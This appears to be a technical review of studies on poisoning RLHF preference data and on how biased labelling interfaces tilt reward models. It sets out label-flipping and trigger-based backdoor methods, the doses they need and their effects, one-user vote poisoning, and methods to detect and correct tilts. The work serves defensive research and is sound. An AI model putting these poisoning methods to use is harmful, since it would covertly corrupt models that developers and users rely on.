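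The researchers used best-of-N to train an 11-billion-parameter policy. In each of three rounds, the policy wrote 32 answers to each prompt, the reward model selected one, and the researchers fine-tuned the policy on the selected answers. They tried six names and two tones on both datasets. In 18 of the 24 combinations, the intended mentions became steadily more common and reached at least 10% of answers. For favourable mentions on HH-RLHF, each of the six names ended up in at least 95% of answers, often where it was irrelevant to the question. Unfavourable mentions spread less, and five combinations stayed at or below 3%.

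The preference labels were only partly responsible for this result. Baumgärtner and colleagues also added planted answers to the examples used to train the starting model, so it already produced some of the wanted mentions. Poisoning succeeded in every case where more than 5.3% of the starting model's answers contained the mention. At that rate, if the mentions were spread evenly across prompts, a set of 32 answers would include at least one for 83% of prompts, and a reward model that always preferred the mention would select it. At a rate of 0.1%, this would happen for only 3% of prompts.

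A presentation effect changes labels but adds nothing to the example answers. These policy results therefore overstate how much a biased labeling screen could change a policy when the starting model hardly ever produces the feature. This matters less for long answers or lists, which most starting models already produce.

As with the injected bold text, few ordinary pairs opposed the added ones, so the 4.6% also understates how one-sided the evidence was.

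### Flipped labels and longer answers

In *RLHFPoison*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2023) reversed 5% of the labels in PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset of about 330,000 comparisons judged for harmlessness, then trained a policy with PPO. Every flip turned a win for the shorter answer into a win for the longer one. Their method, RankPoison, chose pairs whose answers differed greatly in length but little in their score from a clean reward model.

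The control condition, called "random flip", is more informative about interfaces because it resembles one that sometimes sways people towards longer answers. Like RankPoison, it reversed only labels that had favoured the shorter answer, but it drew them at random from all such pairs. The table gives results for clean data, the control and RankPoison, in that order.

| Starting model and data | Reward model scores the longer answer higher | Average answer length, in tokens | Harmful answers |
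|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B, PKU-SafeRLHF | 41.5%, 46.1%, 50.2% | 63, 74, 86 | 7.4%, 13.7%, 9.9% |
| LLaMA-13B, PKU-SafeRLHF | 42.2%, 46.5%, 49.9% | 68, 76, 85 | 4.7%, 12.1%, 5.4% |
| OPT-6.7B, PKU-SafeRLHF | 39.0%, 39.8%, 40.2% | 55, 57, 61 | not reported |
| LLaMA-7B, HH-RLHF | 42.6%, 42.4%, 53.1% | 42, 42, 55 | 20.8%, 27.8%, 20.4% |

If the control flipped labels on 5% of the whole dataset, as RankPoison did, it raised the longer answer's share of wins by 5 percentage points. The preference for longer answers rose by nearly the same amount in the two LLaMA reward models trained on PKU-SafeRLHF, and their policies wrote answers 12% to 16% longer. With HH-RLHF, flipping the same share of labels changed neither the reward model's preference nor the length of the policy's answers. Whether a label change of this size affects the policy therefore depends on the data and the model.

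In the first row, the poisoned reward model scored the longer answer higher only half the time, yet the policy's answers became 36% longer. Poisoning had removed most of the reward model's preference for short answers, and this was enough to change the policy's behaviour. A developer who checked only whether the reward model favoured longer answers overall would have judged it neutral.

The control also raised the share of harmful answers in all three settings where the researchers measured it, even with HH-RLHF, where length did not change. Reward-model accuracy on safety hardly changed (69.9% in both conditions for the first row). Flips chosen without regard to safety sometimes reverse a clear judgement that one answer is harmful, which may explain the increase. An interface would probably reverse fewer of these judgements, since people are easier to sway when two answers seem about equally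 good.

Wang and colleagues found that flipping 1% of labels did not lengthen answers under either method, and that RankPoison had to flip at least 3% to do so. They conclude that RLHF resists poisoning when few labels are flipped, but length is hard to shift because nearly every pair is mixed. Flipping 5% of labels had a much larger effect on exclamation marks, a rarer feature. When they flipped labels to favour answers with more exclamation marks, 76.3% of the policy's answers contained them, compared with 1.7% after clean training.

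### Effects at half a percent

Experiments that altered less than 1% of preference labels are often cited as evidence that preference training is fragile. The researchers chose those labels for maximum effect, and some also used a trigger. In trigger-based poisoning, a model learns to misbehave only when a prompt contains a particular word or phrase. This takes relatively few labels because the ordinary data don't cover such prompts.

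Pathmanathan, Chakraborty and colleagues (2024), in *Is poisoning a real threat to LLM alignment?*, flipped labels in the harmlessness part of HH-RLHF, added a trigger to those prompts, and trained 7-billion-parameter models with DPO. They report that flipping about 212 selected labels, or 0.5% of the data, had a similar effect to flipping 4% or 5% at random. They contrast this with an earlier study in which PPO required at least 4%, but that study chose labels differently, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the training algorithm.

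The equivalence also depends on how long training ran. GPT-4 rated the harmfulness of a Llama 2 model's answers from 1 to 5. After five passes over the data, the model scored 3.42 with 0.5% selected flips and 3.43 with 4% random flips. After two passes, it scored 2.09 with the selected flips and 2.45 with the random ones. On a second measure, which used a clean reward model, the selected flips still had a weaker effect than the random ones after five passes.

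Without the trigger, the attack required flipping a much larger share of the labels. Flipping 25% of labels, chosen for their influence, had about the same effect as flipping 50% at random. An interface has no trigger, so the 0.5% figure greatly overstates how sensitive a policy trained with DPO would be to a small bias in ordinary labels.

Shi, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *SAFER*, provide the best evidence that changing so few labels can matter without a trigger. They analysed a clean reward model's internal activity to find which of about 102,000 safety comparisons had labels that most strongly favoured safe behaviour. They then flipped those labels and trained reward models with 1 and 3 billion parameters on the altered data.

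| Labels flipped | Safety accuracy, selected flips | Safety accuracy, random flips | Chat accuracy, selected flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 92.3% | 92.3% | 89.4% |
| 0.5% | 83.1% | 93.2% | 89.1% |
| 1% | 79.7% | 91.9% | 89.1% |
| 2.5% | 78.1% | 92.0% | 87.7% |
| 5% | 71.8% | 92.8% | 91.3% |

In the smaller model, about 510 selected flips more than doubled the error rate on safety, while ten times as many random flips had no visible effect. The larger model showed the same pattern. Shi and colleagues did not train a policy, so the experiment does not show how much of the damage would have reached behaviour. An interface also would not normally single out the clearest safety judgements, which are probably among the hardest to sway.

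### How the effect grows with the dose

*PoisonBench* (Fu, Sharma and colleagues, 2024) tested 22 language models with up to 32 billion parameters. All of its experiments used a trigger, and the main ones trained the policy with DPO, so they had no separate reward model to measure.

In one set of experiments, researchers rewrote the winning answers in 3% of HH-RLHF pairs to mention Tesla, Starbucks, Trump or immigration. When a trigger was present, mentions rose by an average of 0.7 percentage points in the least affected model and 82 in the most affected. Larger models were more vulnerable in some model families and less so in others. Without the trigger, nearly all the models behaved almost as they did after training on unaltered data.

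For three of the models, Fu and colleagues varied the dose from 0.01% to 5% and fitted a line to the logarithm of how often the name appeared:

$$\log f = a\,r + b$$

Here f is the frequency of mentions and r is the share of pairs poisoned. For Llama-3-8B and Tesla, a is 143.37 and b is −7.41. Five of the six lines fit closely (R² between 0.89 and 0.99), and the other had an R² of 0.71. The next table shows what three of the lines imply, assuming natural logarithms.

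| Share of pairs poisoned | Phi-2, Tesla | Llama-3-8B, Tesla | Qwen-1.5-14B, Trump |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.07% | 0.06% | 0.3% |
| 0.1% | 0.08% | 0.07% | 0.4% |
| 1% | 0.2% | 0.25% | 1.8% |
| 3% | 1.2% | 4.5% | 71% |
| 5% | 8% | 79% | over 100% |

According to Fu and colleagues' log-linear equation, poisoning 0.1% of the data would make mentions of Tesla only 10% to 15% more common than with clean data, and most of the increase comes above 1%. This is nearly the opposite of their interpretation, which is that even a minimal amount of poisoned data can change behaviour dramatically. Still, because the curve is exponential, an amount of poisoned data with no visible effect may be only a few times smaller than one with a very large effect.

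The line can't hold over the whole range, since three of the six fits predict a frequency above 100% at a dose of 5%. For Qwen-1.5-14B and Tesla, the line predicts a frequency of 6% at a dose of 3%, but the main results for that model and dose show a rise of 65 percentage points. The relation is best read as describing the early part of the curve, before mentions become common.

The curve for Shi and colleagues' reward models had the opposite shape. The first 0.5% of flips lowered safety accuracy by 9 points, and the next 4.5% lowered it by only 11 more. Injected lists showed similar diminishing returns. The difference may arise partly because accuracy doesn't measure the size of the reward gap, so a behaviour can keep becoming more common in the policy long after the reward model's accuracy has levelled off.

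Fu and colleagues also flipped 5% of the labels in UltraFeedback to disfavor one quality at a time. With the trigger present, the helpfulness score fell by 21 to 58 points, but the honesty score fell by at most 12. The effect of altering the same share of labels can therefore vary greatly with the quality targeted, possibly because writing an unhelpful answer is easier than learning from examples what makes an answer dishonest.

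In a related test, one-sided flips did nearly as much damage under robust DPO, whose correction is designed for random flips, as under ordinary DPO. The average falls were 28.6 and 30.0 points, respectively.

### Votes from a single user

Many developers now train on feedback from ordinary users, who can't write the model's answers or edit the dataset. In *LLM Hypnosis*, Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) asked whether one such user could change a model for everyone by choosing prompts and voting on the answers. They tested this with invented facts, false financial news and insecure programming habits.

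Their main training set had 2,000 examples, 10% of them poisoned. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model with KTO, an algorithm similar to DPO that learns from separate upvotes and downvotes. They did not use a separate reward model. They first inserted the poisoned examples directly, to see how much preference training could teach. The model then chose the false statement about an invented animal in 97% of multiple-choice questions and repeated the planted content in 93% of open-ended answers. Its score on a general knowledge test hardly changed, going from 63.2% to 62.9%.

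Prompts and votes alone also changed the model's behaviour in all three areas, and the effect persisted when the researchers used DPO. So preference training can change what a model asserts as well as its style. The experiment simulated the user's votes and mixed them with an existing dataset, so it does not show that anyone has done this to a deployed chatbot.

One person could not contribute anywhere near 10% of the feedback in a large service. But Hillel and colleagues cite a 2025 finding that the success of poisoning depends on the number of malicious examples, not their share of the data. This is plausible for an invented animal, because no other users' votes concern it, but less plausible for length or formatting, where millions of ordinary votes would count against the added ones.

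User feedback is also sparse. In Han and colleagues' data, one message in 1,000 received a heart. At that rate, one determined user who gave 200 hearts would add as many as 200,000 ordinary messages receive.

Sincere votes can also push a model in a harmful direction. Han and colleagues found that their reward model sometimes penalised justified refusals, because users rarely respond warmly to them. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) describes a real chat in which a user responded positively after getting around the model's safety training, though the user may not have meant to influence how chatbots respond to other people.

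### How many labels a target policy requires

In *Policy Teaching via Data Poisoning in Learning from Human Preferences*, Nika, Nöther and colleagues (2025) bound the number of pairs an attacker must add to bring a trained policy within a set distance of a chosen target. They assume that the attacker knows everything about the training and can construct a pair with any desired difference between its answers. They also assume that rewards and the policy's log-odds are weighted sums of features.

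The number depends on how much data already exists. For reward-based training with a KL penalty, it also depends on β and on how far the target is from the starting policy. For DPO, it also depends on the size of the parameters that define the two policies. Nika and colleagues conclude that as the target moves further from the starting policy, DPO tends more strongly than reward-based training to stay near its starting point. Their result concerns the most efficient possible attack in a simplified model, so it does not conflict with the small doses that Pathmanathan and colleagues found for DPO with a trigger.

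According to *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (Yang, Xu and Lai, 2026), that analysis implies that the number of added pairs needed grows in proportion to the original dataset. For example, suppose 10,000 mixed pairs are evenly split on some feature, and someone wants the feature to win a larger share. They can flip labels that went against it or add new pairs that favour it.

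| Share of mixed pairs the feature should win | Reward gap | Labels to flip | Pairs to add |
|---|---|---|---|
| 52.5% | 0.10 | 250 | 527 |
| 75% | 1.1 | 2,500 | 10,000 |
| 90% | 2.2 | 4,000 | 40,000 |

Ten times as many mixed pairs would make every number in the last two columns ten times as large. Flipping requires fewer changes because each flip takes a win from one side and gives it to the other. The proportional rule applies only where ordinary labels already provide information about the feature, so it doesn't contradict the finding that the number of malicious examples matters more than their share.

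Yang and colleagues analysed flips alone, under DPO with the same kind of simplified policy. They started from the gradient, which gives the direction and strength with which the labels push the policy's parameters during training. Flipping one label changes it by

$$\Delta g = \beta\,\big(\psi(x, y_{\text{chosen}}) - \psi(x, y_{\text{rejected}})\big)$$

where ψ lists an answer's features as numbers, and "chosen" and "rejected" refer to the original label. The change does not depend on what the policy has learned so far. To see why, suppose the policy's implied reward gives the original label a probability of 80%. That label then pushes with a strength of 0.2, since there is little left to learn from it. The flipped label pushes the other way with a strength of 0.8. The total change is 1, and it would be 1 for any other probability.

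This leads to a minimum number of flips. At the target policy, the unaltered labels push back with some total strength ‖g†‖, and each flip can offset at most 2β of it, so an exact attack needs at least

$$\frac{\lVert g^{\dagger}\rVert}{2\beta}$$

flips. For a fixed g†, a smaller β means more flips, because each one pushes less. Pathmanathan and colleagues found in practice that poisoning had more effect when β was smaller. The two results are compatible, since the push from the unaltered labels also shrinks with β, and a smaller β lets the same preference move the policy further from its starting point.

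Someone flipping labels cannot reach every target, however many they flip, because flips can only combine the differences between answers already in the dataset. If none of the answers mentions Coca-Cola, flipping labels cannot directly teach the policy to prefer mentioning it. Even deciding whether a suitable set of flips exists is computationally hard in general.

### What carries over to a tilted interface

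An interface can change which answer wins but can't add new answers, so it has the same limits as someone who can only flip labels. Experiments that planted new text, such as product mentions in *Best-of-Venom* and *PoisonBench* or invented facts in *LLM Hypnosis*, therefore overstate what an interface can do.

The formula from Yang and colleagues can also be used to compare flipping a few labels with slightly biasing many. Flipping a label changes the gradient by a fixed amount, so raising the probability of the opposite label by one percentage point changes it by a hundredth of that amount on average. If an interface makes people one percentage point more likely to choose the longer answer in each of 10,000 pairs, the expected effect on the gradient is about the same as flipping 100 labels drawn at random from pairs that the shorter answer won. The equivalence is exact only in the simplified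 model, but it suggests that a slight bias can still be harmful when it is spread over many pairs.

A poisoner's main advantage is being able to choose which pairs to alter. In experiments by Shi and colleagues, altering 0.5% of labels, chosen for their influence, reduced safety accuracy more than altering 5% at random. An interface doesn't target influential pairs, so results from selected flips generally overstate its effect per altered label. Results that depend on a trigger overstate it further, because an interface affects all kinds of prompts, and the other preferences expressed in the labels can weaken its effect.

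Among these studies, the control condition of Wang and colleagues most closely resembles a real interface that favours length. It shifted about 5% of labels towards longer answers without selecting the most effective pairs, and after PPO the models' answers were between 0% and 16% longer. A real interface might have a somewhat larger effect, because people are most easily swayed when two answers are similar in quality and one is conspicuously longer, and RankPoison selected roughly these pairs. RankPoison's increases of 12% to 36% could therefore serve as a rough upper estimate for an interface that shifts about 5% of labels, in those models and with one round of PPO.

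Poisoning studies may understate how much an interface can tilt preference labels. Attackers in these studies usually alter 5% of the data or less, partly to avoid detection, but an interface has no such limit. In the delivery game, one rewording of the question moved labels by 10 points. If a chatbot interface had even half that effect on mixed pairs, it would match the highest poisoning rates in most of the studies. The effect would also recur in every new batch of labels, whereas most of these experiments poisoned a dataset once.

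Baumgärtner and colleagues could measure the damage from altered labels because they had clean labels and a clean reward model for comparison. A developer whose annotators all use the same screen has neither, so they can't measure the screen's effect this way. A developer who trains and tests with a single labelling format has the same problem.

Screening for dishonest annotators does not help when the interface tilts their choices, because each person sincerely chose the answer they preferred. Filtering out suspicious labels may not help either. Wang and colleagues removed the 5% of labels that the reward model fit worst, which reduced the average answer from 86 tokens to 77, still well above the 63 from clean training. With a tilted interface, this filter could even make the tilt worse. A reward model that has learned the tilt would fit the labels of people who resisted it less well, so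 the filter would tend to remove those labels.

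## Finding and correcting a tilt before it reaches the policy

Developers can look for a tilt in the labels or in the reward model fitted to them. Label checks take annotators' time, but only they can show that annotators would have chosen differently if the responses had been displayed differently. Reward model checks are easy to repeat, but they show only what the model scores highly, not why.

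### Checking the order of the answers

The easiest label check is for the effect of answer order. If developers randomise the order of the answers and record it, the first answer should win half of all comparisons, and any departure from half measures the order effect. The test uses every pair and requires no repeat labelling, but it misses every effect that depends on the answers' content.

Older datasets often lack a random order, and developers then have to estimate the effect with a model. Cai, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *DIAL*, add an order term b to the Bradley-Terry model:

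$$\log\frac{P(i \succ j)}{1-P(i \succ j)} = s_i - s_j + a\,b$$

Here s is each chatbot's score, and a is 1 if i's answer comes first and −1 if it comes second. The order effect can be estimated only if the comparisons form a loop in which the order effects do not cancel. The simplest loop is one pair compared in both orders. Three chatbots that have each been compared with the other two also suffice, whatever the order, because three effects of equal size can't add up to zero. The method fails if one group of chatbots always comes first and another always second, because an order effect then can't be distinguished from a difference in quality between the groups.

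Cai and colleagues modeled AI judges' preferences on three public benchmarks, with and without a term for presentation order. When nearly all the pairs had the same chatbot first, the fit without the term predicted human choices much worse, while the fit with it stayed stable. Their model of human choices has no order term, so any order effect in the human labels would remain in the scores they treat as the target.

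A tilt is harder to find and correct in reward model training data, because each answer usually appears in only one pair, so the comparisons form no loops. Developers therefore need to randomize the order in which answers are shown, or show a sample of pairs in both orders.

### Relabelling a sample on a second screen

For effects that depend on content, developers have to change the presentation and collect labels again. If bold answers win 52.5% of mixed pairs on one screen and 50% on another, with the same pairs and similar annotators, the difference comes from the screen. The 52.5% alone wouldn't reveal a tilt, because the bold answers may be better.

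Such small differences take many labels to detect. The number of mixed pairs needed to tell a share p from 50% is

$$n = \frac{\big(1.96 \times 0.5 + 0.84\sqrt{p(1-p)}\big)^2}{(p-0.5)^2}$$

where 1.96 corresponds to a two-sided test at the 5% level and 0.84 to an 80% chance of detecting the difference. For 52.5%, this gives about 3,100 mixed pairs. With the 1,600 pairs at which such a tilt reaches twice the sampling error, the test would succeed only about half the time.

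That formula treats the 50% rate as known. When developers have to measure the rate on both screens, each measurement adds sampling error, so they need about twice as many pairs per screen.

| Share won by answers with the feature | Mixed pairs, tested against a known 50% | Mixed pairs per screen, if the other screen gives 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 51% | 19,600 | 39,200 |
| 52.5% | 3,100 | 6,300 |
| 55% | 780 | 1,570 |
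| 60% | 190 | 390 |

If 20% of ordinary pairs are mixed, developers would have to draw nearly 16,000 pairs to obtain 3,100 mixed ones, so it is better to select mixed pairs deliberately. The table treats all labels as independent. If each annotator supplies 50 labels with a correlation of 0.02 between them, the required numbers roughly double.

Showing the same pairs to the same people on both screens reduces the number of judgements needed. If 30% of verdicts change between the screens, in either direction, about 3,800 pairs are enough to detect a net shift of 2.5 points. That takes about 7,500 judgements instead of 12,500. Half the annotators should see each screen first, and the second round should come late enough that they don't remember their answers.

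This test measures the difference between two presentations. If both screens render bold text, the test will not detect an effect of bold that they share.

### Asking annotators to judge the same pair again

Repeating pairs on the same screen measures random error, which determines how many labels the other tests need. It doesn't detect a tilt, because an annotator who always picks the answer with more bold text would make the same choice each time.

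Filtering on this test could therefore make a tilt worse. When Ghafouri and colleagues removed the most inconsistent annotators, the majority verdict on harm changed for 18.6% of prompts. The remaining annotators were more consistent, but their verdicts were not necessarily less affected by the wording or the screen. A developer who filters this way should compare the share of mixed pairs won by each feature before and after.

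### Scoring matched pairs

The most direct way to check a reward model is to have it score two versions of an answer that differ only in the feature being tested. This needs no annotators, so developers can run thousands of pairs on every new reward model. A test with 200 pairs per pattern, the number Zhang and colleagues used, would usually detect a reward model that favours bold in 60% of pairs but miss one that favours it in 55%.

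Developers should record both the share of pairs won and the average difference in score. They should compare that difference with the spread of rewards among answers to the same prompt. An average difference of 0.1 is large if the rewards for those answers usually differ by 0.2, but small if they usually differ by 5.

Deciding whether a preference in matched pairs is an error takes human judgements of the same pairs, and AI judges are a poor substitute. Bharadwaj and colleagues found that three commercial models chose the more sycophantic version about 75% to 85% of the time, while people chose it about half the time. A developer who used those models as the standard would have concluded that a reward model that agreed with people favoured sycophancy too little.

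Matched pairs also cover only the features someone thought to test, and real answers may combine features in ways that changing a single feature doesn't reproduce.

### Looking at margins

A tilt can leave accuracy on held-out pairs unchanged. Suppose the reward model scores every preferred answer 0.6 above the rejected one, and a tilt adds 0.5 to every answer with bold text. The margin rises to 1.1 when only the preferred answer has bold text and falls to 0.1 when only the rejected answer does. Accuracy is still 100%, and if the two kinds of pair are equally common, the average margin is still 0.6.

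Developers can see the tilt by averaging the two groups separately. If the groups are otherwise equally clear, half the difference between their averages is 0.5, the size of the bonus. This check only requires scoring the test set, but it would show the same pattern if bold answers were actually better.

Random label errors affect a reward model's margins differently from a tilt, which raises some and lowers others. In Wu's experiments with swapped labels, all the margins moved towards zero. The share of test pairs the reward model got right with high confidence fell from 39% with clean labels to almost nothing with half swapped, and the share it got wrong with high confidence did not rise.

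### Tests that compare whole reward models

Wu also used statistical tests to detect swapped labels. McNemar's test compares two reward models on the same test pairs and counts only the pairs that exactly one model gets right. With 10% of labels swapped, the counts averaged about 520 pairs that only the clean model got right and 445 that only the other model did.

| Labels swapped | Fall in accuracy | Comparisons in which McNemar's test found a difference |
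|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.9 points | 64% |
| 20% | 2.5 points | 100% |
| 30% | 4.5 points | 100% |

A second test, which compared groups of five reward models trained with different random seeds, detected the swaps at every rate, including 10%.

Both tests need a reference to compare the suspect reward model with. Wu could train clean models on the original labels. A developer with only one set of labels has no such reference, and cannot tell from an accuracy of 66% whether better labels would have given 67%.

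The same tests could be more practical for presentation effects, because neither screen has to be unbiased. A developer could assign annotators to two screens at random, train several reward models on each set of labels, and test whether the two groups of models make different choices. Some models trained on the same labels must differ only in their seed, since retraining alone also changes a model's choices. The test would show whether the screen affects the reward, and matched pairs could then show which features it affects. This would require a second full set of labels and several training runs.

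### Which reward model tests predict the policy

Few studies have compared reward models' test results with the policies those models produce. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (Frick, Li and colleagues, 2024) did so for nine reward models. Each one ranked 16 answers to each of 8,000 prompts, and the researchers used its rankings to train a separate copy of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with DPO. They then put the nine policies on Chatbot Arena, where visitors cast 12,190 votes on them and a few comparison models.

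Four of the nine policies scored slightly below the model they had started from, but the differences were within the margin of error. The best predictor of a policy's score was accuracy, meaning how often its reward model agreed with individual human votes. How well the reward model ranked 20 existing chatbots overall predicted almost nothing about the score. The reward model's results on its weakest categories of prompt were a better predictor than its average across categories, with a correlation that peaked at 0.80. Frick and colleagues suggest that a policy can exploit any area in which its reward model is weak.

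With only nine reward models, a correlation of 0.80 is compatible with a true value from about 0.3 to 0.96. The researchers also compared many measures, so the best one probably looks better than it is.

The result has a more basic limitation as a way to find a tilt. The accuracy test and the final vote both came from Chatbot Arena, so a presentation effect on that site would raise scores on both. When Frick and colleagues adjusted the final scores for style, the correlation with accuracy on human votes fell slightly, while the correlation with tests of factual and mathematical correctness did not change. Developers who worry about presentation should therefore give correctness tests some weight, even though those tests predicted the raw votes less well.

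Among these top reward models, RewardBench scores correlated negatively with the policies' scores. For several of the corrections below, the evidence that quality did not suffer comes from RewardBench.

An older test checks whether a reward model's scores depend on the question. *The Trickle-Down Impact of Reward (In-)Consistency on RLHF* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2023) paired similar prompts that need different answers, such as the primary colours for mixing paint and for mixing light. Reward models with 7 billion parameters chose the matching answer 53.6% of the time, compared with 82.8% for people. Policies trained with more consistent reward models gave more useful answers. The test can expose a model that scores mainly by style, but a model that adds a fixed bonus for bold text could still pass when the two answers have similar formatting.

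None of these studies predicts how much more often a policy will use a particular feature. The reward gap is a better guide than accuracy, but developers still have to count the feature in the policy's answers during training.

### Deleting pairs or splitting the reward

Zhang and colleagues compared two ways of removing a preference for formatting. The simpler was to delete every pair in which either answer had bold text or a list, which removed 57% of the data.

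The other was to train a reward model with two outputs, one for quality (r_A) and one for formatting (r_D). Their sum has to explain the labels. An additional loss, calculated over each batch of answers, pushes everything related to formatting into the second output:

$$\mathcal{L}_C = \big|\rho(r_A, n)\big| - \rho(r_D, n)$$

Here n is the amount of formatting in an answer, such as the number of bold words, and ρ is the correlation. The loss is lowest when the quality output has no correlation with formatting and the formatting output has a correlation of 1. After training, developers discard the formatting output. (The paper states that the evaluation used the formatting output, which must be a slip.)

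Bold text is so rare that many batches contain none, and the correlation is meaningless in those batches. Zhang and colleagues therefore grouped pairs by whether they contained bold text, and skipped the additional loss for batches without it.

| Method | Prefers bold | Prefers lists | Chat | Hard chat | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 89.0% | 92.5% | 98.3% | 71.4% | 83.1% | 85.1% |
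| Delete pairs with formatting | 49.0% | 52.5% | 92.2% | 64.4% | 75.5% | 81.4% |
| Two outputs, bold only, no grouping | 56.0% | – | 84.2% | 63.3% | 75.8% | 81.0% |
| Two outputs, bold only, grouped | 54.5% | – | 98.0% | 72.5% | 83.3% | 88.6% |
| Two outputs, bold and lists, grouped | 50.5% | 53.0% | 97.2% | 72.8% | 82.9% | 89.7% |

Deleting the pairs that contained lists removed the preference for lists but made the reward model worse in every category. Zhang and colleagues attribute the decline to the smaller dataset. That may be only part of the explanation, because at least 30,000 pairs remained, and other work found that about 10,000 were often enough to do well on RewardBench. Deletion also removes most examples of questions that call for a list, such as requests for instructions. Deleting only the pairs in which one answer has a list and the other doesn't would lose less data. Pairs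 with lists in both answers could stay, because they give little evidence about whether a list is better than none.

With grouping, the two-output model removed nearly all of the preference for formatting, with almost no drawback. But the loss removes any correlation between reward and formatting, including one that arises because better answers tend to have more formatting. If the loss worked perfectly on such data, the reward model would have to penalise formatting in answers of equal quality. The corrected models still favoured formatting very slightly in the matched pairs, so there is no sign of this penalty there. Zhang and colleagues did not train a policy with the corrected reward, so its effect on behaviour is untested.

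### Training on rewritten answers

Bharadwaj and colleagues corrected finished reward models by training them further. They took pairs in which neither answer had a given feature, had GPT-4o rewrite the rejected answer to include it, and kept the original winner as preferred. They mixed in ordinary Chatbot Arena pairs to keep the data realistic.

On average across the five features, the reward models' disagreement with the human majority fell from 39.4% to 32.5% of matched pairs. The gap between how often reward models and people chose the version with the feature fell from 20.5 to 10.0 percentage points. RewardBench scores hardly changed.

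| Feature | Change in disagreement with people |
|---|---|
| Vagueness | −22.8 points |
| Jargon | −17.1 points |
| Length | −3.4 points |
| Agreement with the user | +3.8 points |
| Structure | +4.7 points |

The method helped most with features that reward models chose more often than people did. Before correction, reward models chose the structured version as often as people did and the agreeing version less often. The method overcorrected the reward models in both cases.

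The feature appears only in the losing answers of the new pairs, so the new data contain a tilt against it, created in the same way as the injected tilt towards bold text. Developers could avoid choosing the direction in advance by adding matched pairs labelled by people, but this would cost more, and the labels would include any effect of the screen those people used.

### Bias terms for annotators

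Ferrara and colleagues put the correction into the policy's training. Their method, BA-DPO, adds a bias θ to the ordinary DPO loss:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log\sigma\big(u + \theta_k\,(\delta_{\text{chosen}} - \delta_{\text{rejected}})\big)$$

Here u is the difference in implied reward between the chosen and rejected answers, k identifies the annotator, and δ is 1 for an answer with the feature and 0 otherwise. The bias explains part of each label, so the policy has less to learn from that label.

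Suppose two answers are equally good, but annotators have a bias of 1 (in log-odds) towards the one with the feature, so it wins 73% of the time. In ordinary DPO, each label would at first push the policy with a strength of 0.5, so the net push would favour the feature. With the bias term, a label for the feature pushes with a strength of 0.27 and a label against it with a strength of 0.73. The 73% of labels for the feature and the 27% against it then cancel exactly.

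In tests with planted biases towards certain first names, BA-DPO removed 81% to 95% of the change that DPO had caused. With one bias term shared by all annotators, the smaller model signed with women's names 55% of the time, compared with 96% after DPO. Using a separate term for each annotator produced almost the same policy. The policy receives no information about who voted, so only the average bias can reach it. Developers can therefore use the method without knowing annotators' identities.

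With the real annotators in MultiPref, the method removed about half of the lengthening. The table gives the smaller model's results. The last column shows how much better the policy's implied reward predicted held-out labels for pairs of answers that differed greatly in length than for other pairs.

| Training method | Average tokens | Advantage on pairs that differ in length |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 289 | – |
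| DPO | 385 | 12.6 points |
| BA-DPO, shared bias | 341 | 1.9 points |
| BA-DPO, bias per annotator | 335 | 0.1 points |
| DPO with a length penalty (R-DPO) | 311 | −4.0 points |
| Group-DRO | 390 | 12.2 points |

The length penalty shortened answers more, but Ferrara and colleagues interpret the negative figure as a new preference for short answers. At its published strength, the penalty cut answers to 138 tokens and raised Markdown use to 70%, higher than after ordinary DPO. BA-DPO has a similar weakness, because it corrects only the features developers declare. When the researchers declared only one of the two planted biases, the other stayed in the policy.

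Group-DRO, a method for handling disagreement among annotators, gives more weight to groups whose labels the model fits badly. It did not reduce length bias, because all the groups shared that bias.

Developers can't tell from the votes how much of the average preference is bias, so BA-DPO relies on an assumption. By default, training starts from the original policy with a bias of zero. In practice, the bias term then absorbs most of the shared preference, so the feature stays about as common as before. Developers can instead set a target, such as using the feature in half of all answers.

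### A penalty for agreement

Shapira and colleagues derive a correction for sycophancy that changes the policy as little as possible. They look for the policy closest to the ordinary optimum, as measured by KL divergence, that does not agree with a user's false belief more often than the starting model did. The answer is to subtract a penalty λ from the reward of every agreeing answer to such a prompt. With β as the KL coefficient,

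$$\lambda(x) = \max\left\{0,\; \beta \log\frac{m_1(x)}{m_0(x)}\right\}$$

where m₁ and m₀ are the average weights e^(r/β) of agreeing and correcting answers. Training multiplies the odds of agreement by m₁/m₀, and the penalty divides them by e^(λ/β). This value of λ makes the two cancel. If training would have reduced agreement anyway, the penalty is zero.

When the rewards of the two kinds of answer have the same distribution apart from a gap of 0.5, the penalty is 0.5, whatever β is. Otherwise it depends on β. If both have normally distributed rewards, the expression inside the braces becomes

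$$(\mu_1 - \mu_0) + \frac{\sigma_1^2 - \sigma_0^2}{2\beta}$$

where μ is the mean and σ² the variance. With equal means and variances of 1.1 and 1.0, the penalty at β = 0.1 is still 0.5, because more of the highest-scoring answers are agreeing ones. Developers who had merely removed the gap in mean reward would have left this incentive in place.

Calculating a penalty for each prompt takes a lot of computation, so Shapira and colleagues also describe a single penalty for all prompts that contain a false belief, which keeps average agreement from rising. Both versions return agreement only to the starting model's rate, so they would do little for models that were already highly sycophantic before preference training.

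The method requires a detector for agreement and a way to tell when the user is wrong. Errors in the detector can undo most of the benefit. Suppose 30% of the starting model's answers agree with the user, the reward gap is 0.5 and β is 0.1. Without a penalty, the optimal policy agrees 98% of the time. A perfect detector would bring this back to 30%. A detector that always misses one kind of agreement, which makes up a fifth of the starting model's agreeing answers, would bring it down only to 93%, because the policy would shift to that kind. Implied agreement and selective framing are likely to be the hardest to detect.

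Shapira and colleagues did not test the penalty. They cite a 2024 experiment by Papadatos and Freedman in which subtracting an agreement signal from the reward reduced sycophancy under best-of-N. Best-of-N only chooses among the starting model's own answers, so it optimizes less strongly against a detector than long training would.

### Why corrections for random noise do not help

Losses designed for noisy labels usually undo the shrinkage that random flips cause, by pushing every preference away from 50%:

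$$P = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{P' - \frac{1}{2}}{1-2s}$$

where P′ is the observed share, P the corrected one and s the flip rate. Applied to a tilt, this makes matters worse. If two answers are equally good and a presentation effect gives one of them 52.5% of the votes, a correction for 10% random flips treats the true preference as 53.1%. The reward gap grows from 0.10 to 0.13.

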